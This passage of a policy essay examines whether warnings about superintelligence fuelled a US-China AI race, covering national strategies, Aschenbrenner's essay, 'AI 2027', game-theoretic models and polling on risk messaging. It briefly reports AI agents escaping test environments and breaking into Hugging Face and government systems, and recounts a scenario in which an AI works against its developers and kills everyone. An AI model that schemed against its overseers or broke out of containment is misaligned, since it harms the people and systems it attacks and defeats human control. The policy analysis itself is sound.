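Two professors who had advised on the plan told the New York Times that the match was a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, comparing it to the Soviet satellite that shocked America in 1957. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) and CNAS (2017) both repeat the story, but the two professors are its only sources. The Belfer Center's summary of a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee traces the whole effort to President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the defeat.

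Other evidence suggests that officials took the match seriously. In April 2016, Chinese military thinkers held a workshop on what it meant for command decisions. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes the Chinese military's interest in the match. Elsa Kania, who studies that military, later explained that Go roughly resembles warfare in strategy and tactics, so a program that mastered it might lead to one that could help commanders. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017, the government banned news outlets from covering it.

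To justify the plan, the State Council described AI in the opening chapter as a new engine of growth, a focus of international competition, and a help with an ageing population, national security and social stability (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The chapter did not mention AlphaGo. The council wanted the core AI industry to produce 1 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Ding cites an estimate of about 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the target required growth of about 38% a year for 13 years. In one paragraph, the council covered risks to jobs, privacy, law and international relations, but not human extinction, and asked for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

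Some of China's AI policy predates the AlphaGo match, though the match probably made AI a higher priority. Robin Li of Baidu had proposed his "China Brain" project a year earlier, and the State Council's "Internet Plus" programme dates from 2015. In May 2016, only two months after the match, government agencies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which CSET has translated, to carry out the 2015 programme and find new sources of growth.

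The other event that alarmed Chinese officials was the Obama administration's publication of three reports on AI in late 2016. Kania says in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that the reports received more attention in China than in the United States, and that people in China expected a major American strategy to follow. That strategy had not really appeared by 2019. In the first report, American officials had written that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. China was therefore responding partly to a rival programme that did not exist, and to reports in which officials had set the warnings aside.

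Risk advocates may have influenced China's plan indirectly, since they had helped DeepMind find its first investors. If DeepMind had started two or three years later, AlphaGo would probably have come later too. But Chinese leaders wanted growth and better weapons anyway, and *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, by Triolo and Webster, includes an analysis that emphasizes domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare. A later AlphaGo match would have removed only one of China's reasons for urgency.

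### Britain from Bletchley to growth

Britain is the clearest case of a government acting on a warning. On 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and said some experts thought it would never happen. But he thought leaders had a responsibility to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were warning of it themselves. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and said the £100 million already invested in its predecessor was more than any other country had spent on AI safety.

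Sunak had heard the argument, acted within months of the statement, and gave the argument as his reason at the time. ChatGPT had made all of AI seem more urgent, but that does not explain why he funded tests of whether people might lose control of a superintelligence.

In the same speech he refused to "rush to regulate" and promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, nearly ten times the investment in safety. He also said that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. The institute served both his concern about AI and his desire for more of it in Britain.

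At the summit, countries including the United States and China endorsed a declaration that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the UK government reported. Later hosts changed the emphasis. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

After Sunak lost the July 2024 election, the new Labour government quickly asked for a plan from Matt Clifford, an investor who had represented Sunak in preparing the Bletchley summit. Soon afterwards, it shelved the supercomputer to save money. Clifford's report, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, 2025), was mainly about growth. In its foreword, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that Britain risked falling behind America and China. Clifford recommended increasing the computing power available to public researchers at least twentyfold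 by 2030. The government accepted all 50 of his recommendations, and in a press release (UK government, 2025) it called this a "marked move" from its predecessor's approach.

Clifford mainly argued that investing in AI was an "asymmetric bet" for Britain. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from the computers and skills it had paid for, but if progress continued, a country with no stake in advanced AI would see others decide the future of science and work. He also wanted British companies at the frontier so that Britain could influence AI's "values, safety and governance". That resembles the race argument in a milder form, but he was comparing Britain's prospects with and without a large AI industry, and his argument did not involve extinction.

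A month later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw this as a significant change, though Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, covered chemical and biological weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse, but not the loss of control that Sunak had described. The institute still worked on that subject, and by September 2025 it was among the backers of the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, for AlgorithmWatch). Kyle also told Parliament, in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that none of the planned prosperity would be possible unless Britain could reduce AI's risks.

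There is little sign that the Bletchley warnings caused the turn to growth. A weak economy and a new government explain it well enough. The warnings did lead Britain to set up an institute that could test frontier models, and Clifford counted the institute among the country's attractions for AI companies.

### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages. He had worked on OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence before the company dismissed him that April. His essay tied the warning about advanced AI to the case for racing to build it more closely than any other widely read text.

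He began by forecasting AI progress from recent trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together these made a roughly tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. A gain of about that size had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He thought another such jump by 2027 could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job. Millions of copies might then do a decade's research in a year and reach superintelligence.

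Aschenbrenner thought researchers could probably solve alignment but had not yet done so, and could easily fail if they had to hurry. He also thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He therefore wanted America to protect its laboratories from Chinese spies, build its data centres at home, and bring the work under a government project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, would let Americans stop to deal with safety problems. Once America was clearly ahead, he thought, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for not competing.

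This is a better argument for racing than Altman's in 2015, because it explains how being ahead could make AI safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a team that is far ahead can take more precautions without losing the race. But the argument depends on America using its lead to improve safety, and on China not responding to a declared American project by speeding up or trying to sabotage it.

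Readers acted most quickly on the forecast. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, with backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By August 2025 the firm managed more than $1.5 billion, the Wall Street Journal reported. It returned 47% after fees in the first half of that year, compared with about 6% for the American stock market. It bought shares in companies likely to profit from AI, including chipmakers and power suppliers, and had a stake in Anthropic.

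The fund shows that a text about catastrophe can attract money, since investors hired its author to act on his predictions. The fund's effect on AI was probably small. Money spent on existing shares goes to the previous owner, not the company, though heavy buying can make it cheaper for the company to raise money later. The largest American technology companies were already planning to spend more than $300 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, about 200 times the fund's size. The fund also gave Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the boom he had predicted, although he wrote the essay before he had that interest.

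Politicians also read Aschenbrenner's essay. Ivanka Trump recommended it on X in September 2024, shortly before her father was elected president again. Aschenbrenner had expected the American government to take over the AI laboratories within a few years, but it has not done so.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

American policy had been fairly cautious in 2023. That October, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order came five months after the extinction statement, though Biden's aide Bruce Reed told the Associated Press that the president had also found plenty to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

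In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI and data-centre companies would get long-term government contracts, and the defence secretary would give their suppliers top priority for materials. The commissioners did not mention in the recommendation that anyone might lose control of such a system.

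The proposal came five months after *Situational Awareness* and resembles parts of it, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Altman had already used the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" in his 2015 email to Musk, and the commission's job is to assess risks from China. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commissioners offered hardly any evidence that China had a comparable programme. The commissioners' definition of AGI still owed something to the risk advocates, since without the idea of a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, there would have been no obvious prize to race for.

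Congress did not set up the programme. In November 2025 President Trump started the Genesis Mission. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose was to use AI for scientific research in government laboratories.

Trump's other policies were openly competitive. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A week later, American technology shares fell because of a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to American Affairs, policymakers and business commentators widely called the model's release a Sputnik moment but overstated its technical advances. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In July, the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*, which described a contest for "global dominance"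 and compared it to the space race. The plan did include research on how AI models work and tests for national security risks.

The people behind these policies mostly rejected the warnings. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no model had improved itself rapidly and left the others behind. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build one. This administration was competing for markets and military strength, and it had reasons to do that apart from the warnings of Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

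### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, took the opposite view of racing from Aschenbrenner's. Its main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain.

In the story, OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and the American government draws closer to the company. By autumn 2027 a model called Agent-4 does most of the research, and staff find signs that it is working against them. A committee must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it because China is only months behind, and a few years later the AI kills everyone. In the other, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds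 systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power.

"AI 2027" says its happier ending is not a recommendation, and it mainly asks readers to take the possibility seriously and discuss it. But the story plainly warns against racing. Fear of China leads the committee to keep using a system it has good reason to distrust.

In May 2025 Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027" and worried about such things. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause development if necessary. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He thought the pope might be able to offer the moral leadership that governments could not.

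Vance's answer resembles the committee's reasoning in the story's fatal ending. There is no sign that the story made him favour racing more than before. It may have done so, since in it China steals the model and stays close behind, but it is at least as likely that he already believed in a race when he gave the Paris speech three months earlier and simply kept that belief. The story did lead him to discuss a pause in public, though he did not commit to one.

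### Is the story of a race the real danger?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, has argued for years that talk of a race can do harm by itself. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of an actual race, and of somebody winning it, from the danger of the talk, which can make governments suspicious and less willing to cooperate. He welcomed the Bletchley Declaration as a sign of international agreement in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023). By 2025 he was more alarmed, and argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was sprinting to superintelligence, and that American companies and politicians used the idea of a Chinese sprint to resist regulation.

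In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman granted the racers' main premise and argued that it counts against racing. Suppose superintelligence really would give one country a decisive military advantage. A rival about to lose everything might then attack first. Both countries would have less time to make their systems safe, and whoever ran the winning project could escape democratic control. (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar point in March 2025, when they warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite sabotage.)

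Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. Many people assume they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to race whatever the other does. To illustrate the difference between the two dilemmas with invented numbers, suppose that sole control of a superintelligence is worth 4 to a country, an agreement that nobody builds one is worth 3, and defeat or a disaster is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

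| Chance that the winner loses control | The country's choice | Value if its rival holds back | Value if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| 0% | Race | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | Race | 2 | 1 |

If the winner is sure to keep control, a country does better by racing whether or not its rival races. If there is a 50% chance of losing control, racing is better only against a rival that races, so the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a 75% chance of losing control, that threshold falls to 20%. The switch from the first dilemma to the second comes at a 25% chance of losing control, above which racing is no longer better against a rival that holds back.

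A warning can therefore push a government in either direction. An official who believes only that superintelligence would be powerful will want to race, while one who also believes that nobody could control it has a reason to negotiate. For an agreement to work, both governments have to believe that nobody could control it, and each has to be able to check that the other is keeping its word. Vance questioned whether these conditions would hold when he doubted that China would pause.

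Defenders of racing reply that the United States and China would be rivals even if no one had warned about superintelligence, and the record largely supports them. China's State Council wrote in 2017 of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI, long before American politicians discussed AGI. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and gave China's military as the main reason.

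But competition for industry and weapons is different from a race to a superintelligence that decides everything. A country can come second in electric cars or drones and try again, so it has no reason to abandon all caution to win. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he accepts that the competition is real, but thinks that a strategy based on a single finishing line could turn out far worse than the threat it is meant to meet. Chinese policy is at least a mix of racing and restraint. Days after *Winning the Race* came out, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Di mentions in *China's AI Strategy*, at a conference in Shanghai. A country that is behind has its own reasons to favour international rules, so the plan is only modest evidence of restraint.

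The idea of a final, decisive race came largely from people worried about AI, including Bostrom and later Aschenbrenner. They made an existing rivalry sound more urgent. The American commission seems to have acted on that urgency, but the government itself had not by the end of 2025.

### What governments have done to restrain AI

Warnings have also produced laws. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount. The EU's AI Act, adopted the next year, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the Commission had first proposed the act in 2021, mainly to deal with harms such as discrimination. In California the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, helped draft a bill that would have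 made developers test for catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but a year later signed a milder law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Influence on lawmakers did not always produce restraint. Loi and colleagues point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They present this as a way for people worried about the distant future to influence policy. In May 2024, the four senators proposed that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. The figure came from an earlier commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, so the fellowship was not largely responsible for it, but the fellowship evidently did not make the senators want less AI.

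The American government became stricter in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos models showed how well AI could hack. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for giving officials access to the best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let it restore them until 1 July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Anthropic had to negotiate without established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Trump's order states that it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded in October 2026 that the result was licensing in practice.

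This was the strongest restraint the United States had yet placed on a frontier laboratory, even though the administration had dismissed the doomers. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos may have helped, but officials now had in front of them a working system that could break into computers. Like AlphaGo in China, it influenced a government more than years of argument had. The episode also persuaded Hassabis that Washington needed a sturdier arrangement. In July he proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and answerable to the American government, that could test models before release and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

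British politicians also reacted to incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures on 12 October. That month ministers also proposed a clause that would let them inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far the rules should go.

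In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They included the lack of any legal right to examine models and of any power to stop a dangerous one. So three years after Sunak founded the institute, it still needed companies' permission to do its work. The committee argued for regulation on the grounds of growth, which had been Sunak's reason not to rush into it. Its members said that Britain would not get the full economic benefit of AI unless people trusted it, and that agents breaking out of test environments and into government systems had damaged that trust.

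International action has been slower. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot force them to agree, and in September the US Treasury Secretary had already ruled out an American pause.

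## How should warnings be worded so that they do not feed the race?

An ideal warning would persuade people that advanced AI is dangerous without making them want to build it. Researchers have tested how warnings change people's opinions, but nearly all their participants were members of the public, not the founders, investors and officials whose reactions matter most to the race.

### Experiments on extinction warnings

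The largest experiments tested a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, which means they recorded them in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

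The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third experiment. Even right after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

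Hoes and Gilardi also found that the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The effect is small but roughly what an attention hazard requires, since the warnings made AI seem more powerful. However, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so their answers mixed belief in AI's power with fear of it. The difference matters because a founder has to believe strongly in AI's power without fearing it too much. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's "perceived power" in the second experiment, but their main article does not report the answers. They did not ask whether people wanted to invest in AI or work on it.

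An older experiment, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, came closer to measuring support for a race. The researchers gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. Most had little effect, but people who read that a race could lead to a catastrophic war became less keen on investing in military AI. Many participants saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China, so the researchers concluded that a warning about a race has to explain the trade-off.

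Nate Soares of MIRI tested a much longer warning at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

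The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The pattern is still plausible. Newcomers had the most to learn from the talk, and they are also the people most likely to get the idea that superintelligence is possible from a warning.

### Which messages move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though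 they did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether an extinction warning has no effect or makes some people want to build AI. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that most people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between an AI takeover and their lives. They add that people already working on AI safety are unusual because warnings of extinction moved them. If so, advocates are poor judges of which warnings work on other people.

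A real incident may persuade people better than an argument. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned dials to show their reactions. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in.

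Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to scripts at random, so the break-in may not explain the whole result. But governments have reacted similarly to incidents. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that executives' warnings are good marketing, since half of this audience did not believe them.

### Do Americans want a race?

After years of warnings, most Americans want AI to slow down. In September 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to Labow in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In April, a majority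 of registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

Many of the same people would still like America to win. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was very or extremely important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and only 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. None of these polls can show what people would have thought without the warnings, but there is little sign that the warnings have made the public want to race.

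Knowing more about AI seems to make people both more worried about extinction and more concerned about competing with other countries. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, tested people on what AI could already do. Among those who scored highest, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But the high scorers were also more likely to call competition with other countries a good reason to develop it (65% compared with 53%). In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), people who said they were more familiar with AI also cared more about American leadership. These are only correlations, and people who follow technology closely may differ from others in many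 ways.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, just over half of respondents who work in AI supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in any other group listed, although even more of them supported heavily regulated development. A wording that makes the public more cautious might therefore have a different effect on the people who decide what to build.

### The case for saying little

Some early safety researchers thought they should speak mainly to specialists. Legg, for instance, worried in 2011 that wider alarm could start an arms race. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, partly because the work might help people build more powerful systems. When researchers in this tradition published, they often used mild language, as in the Puerto Rico letter of 2015.

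The weakness of this approach is that specialists are the people most able to build the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped train people who took jobs in universities and government, but also in AI laboratories. Quietly warning a few thousand gifted engineers and rich investors may do more to start a race than publicly warning millions of people who could never join it.

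Advocates have since turned to the public. All the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, but one paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million.

### The case for asking for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think only an international ban can prevent extinction, and that governments will not agree to one unless people understand why they need it. They put the warning in the title of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and that good intentions would not help. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

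Trippenbach and colleagues think a message as stark as the book's title may make people defensive, so that they notice it but dismiss it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

But support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative a pollster offers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. And 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read out, so that last figure is probably too high. It still suggests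 that advocates would win more support for a conditional halt than for a permanent one.

People also seem to distinguish superintelligence from AI in general. In October 2026, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems, as Mousicos wrote in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

A larger risk is that ambitious founders will believe the part about superintelligence being possible, perhaps soon, and reject the part about everyone dying.

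### The case for saying there is no prize

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, tries to remove the temptation to race. In 2024 he called the competition to build AGI a "suicide race". He argued that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that if nobody can control AGI, every side loses as soon as anyone builds it. In October 2025 his institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported it. The signatories included Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and an adviser to the pope on AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. They have little in common politically, which suggests that the appeal of this warning isn't limited to one party.

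*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) formally sets out a case much like Katzke and Futerman's, that a moratorium serves a country's own interests if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. A government does not have to care about humanity to act on this argument. Its beliefs about the harm matter as much as the truth, so warnings can change its policy.

The argument that there is no prize does not persuade anyone who expects to keep control of the AI, and most of the people running frontier laboratories hope to. It also gets weaker as alignment research succeeds, because each better method of controlling AI makes the prize look more real. Advocates who said there was no prize then have to explain why the new method won't work on a superintelligence.

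### The case for rejecting the idea of superintelligence

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, object to talk of superintelligence altogether. They think that warning about it makes companies' products sound more powerful than they are and lets the companies avoid responsibility for biased decisions, badly paid data workers and stolen writing. In 2021 they and two colleagues compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without understanding them. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna asked readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Of all the approaches, this one gives a founder the least reason to build AGI, because its supporters deny that AGI is a real thing to build.

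Calling these systems only parrots also means ignoring a lot of evidence. Kestin and Soares note that AI can now win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. The break-in at Hugging Face is also hard to dismiss as imaginary. A listener who is told this and then sees what the systems can do has reason to distrust the critics about present harms as well.

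Hoes and Gilardi's results also weaken the complaint about distraction, but only for the public. Politicians have less time and may have to choose which risks to address. Message tests give the critics mixed support. Warnings about jobs and children did well, but messages about inequality were among the less persuasive, except with people aged 25 to 34.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take AI more seriously but do not expect a sudden superintelligence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. The two expect AI to spread at a similar pace, limited by how fast companies and laws can change. They want governments to make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, and warn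 that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power.

This approach gives governments useful things to do without giving anyone a reason to race for a single finishing line. But it assumes that slow adoption of AI will give people time to react. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the attack didn't depend on anyone adopting them. And if AI speeds up research inside the laboratories, it could become much more capable before most businesses have changed how they work.

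### One warning, rewritten

The table gives invented versions of this plain warning in each manner: "Within a few years, a company could build a superintelligence that escapes human control and kills everyone."

| Manner | The warning | What it claims about AI's power | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| For specialists | "We need better ways to check that very capable AI systems pursue the goals we intend." | AI will be very capable, but it gives no date | Research on alignment |
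| Halt | "If anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die, so governments must stop them all." | AI could overpower humanity, perhaps soon | An international ban |
| No prize | "Whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it, so nobody can win this race." | AI could overpower humanity, including its owners | An agreement between rivals |
| Present harms | "Companies are selling unreliable software as a thinking machine, and workers and children are paying for its mistakes." | AI is weaker than companies say | Rules for products on sale now |
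| Normal technology | "AI will change our lives over decades, as electricity did, and we should prepare for its failures." | AI will matter a great deal, but slowly | Stronger institutions and better security |

The investor in the earlier example puts a start-up's chance of building AGI at 1% and will not pay $10 million for a stake in it. Suppose the demand for a halt raises his estimate to 5% but also convinces him that success has a 90% chance of ending in ruin. He then values the stake at $2.5 million and still refuses. If the demand raises his estimate without convincing him of the danger, he buys the stake.

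The version for someone who wants to win has the same weakness, but it is harder to accept only half of it, because it mentions the power of superintelligence only to deny that the owner would have that power. The warnings about present harms and about AI as a normal technology leave the investor's 1% unchanged or lower it. They would do the least to attract his money, but also the least to prepare him for a superintelligence if one is coming. Nobody has tested any of this on real investors.

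### Is it honest to leave out the main fear?

An advocate cannot choose a sentence from that table based only on its effect, because the sentences contradict each other. Gebru and Bender think superintelligence is a fantasy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change. An advocate who expects superintelligence within five years would mislead listeners about his greatest worry by borrowing their words.

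Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, but they advise campaigners to talk to the public about jobs and children instead, hoping that public pressure will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this sort of campaign. The letter expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction, but not for organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI.

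The objection is fair if campaigners don't believe the message or hide what they want the rules for. It is weaker if they think the present harms are real and simply mention them first. A doctor can start with the symptom that bothers a patient, as long as she goes on to explain the more serious disease. Similarly, the sequence Engagious recommends begins with jobs, children and privacy, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in and then to the threat AI could pose to humanity, and ends with specific laws.

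Leaving out the main fear can also produce the wrong laws. A rule that keeps chatbots from befriending children would not stop a company from training a superintelligence, but a public that had heard only about children might reasonably think the problem was solved. Campaigners might then struggle to explain that they had been worried about something else all along. Soares had a milder version of this trouble. When he praised OpenAI in 2015, he expressed his optimism and left out his pessimism, and he corrected that praise six years later.

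Honesty restricts the other wordings too. Many safety researchers think that controlling a superintelligence would be very hard but perhaps possible, so they can't truthfully say that there is no prize. They can say only that the winner would probably not live to enjoy it, which is less catchy, and a confident founder could still expect to be the exception. Advocates who are unsure when superintelligence might arrive should admit it, even though a near date gets more attention.

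### Can silence still help?

In 2005 an advocate could have kept the idea of superintelligence from at least a few ambitious people by staying quiet, though they might have read about it in Kurzweil instead. By 2025 Bryson Gillette's pollsters could tell respondents, as background, that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI. Those companies have far larger audiences than any safety group, and ChatGPT has shown people more than any essay could. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI was developing faster than they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

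If advocates stopped talking now, people would still hear that superintelligence was coming, but mostly from the companies building it. They would no longer hear the claim that nobody knows how to control it, which is the only part of the warning that gives an ambitious listener a reason to hold back.

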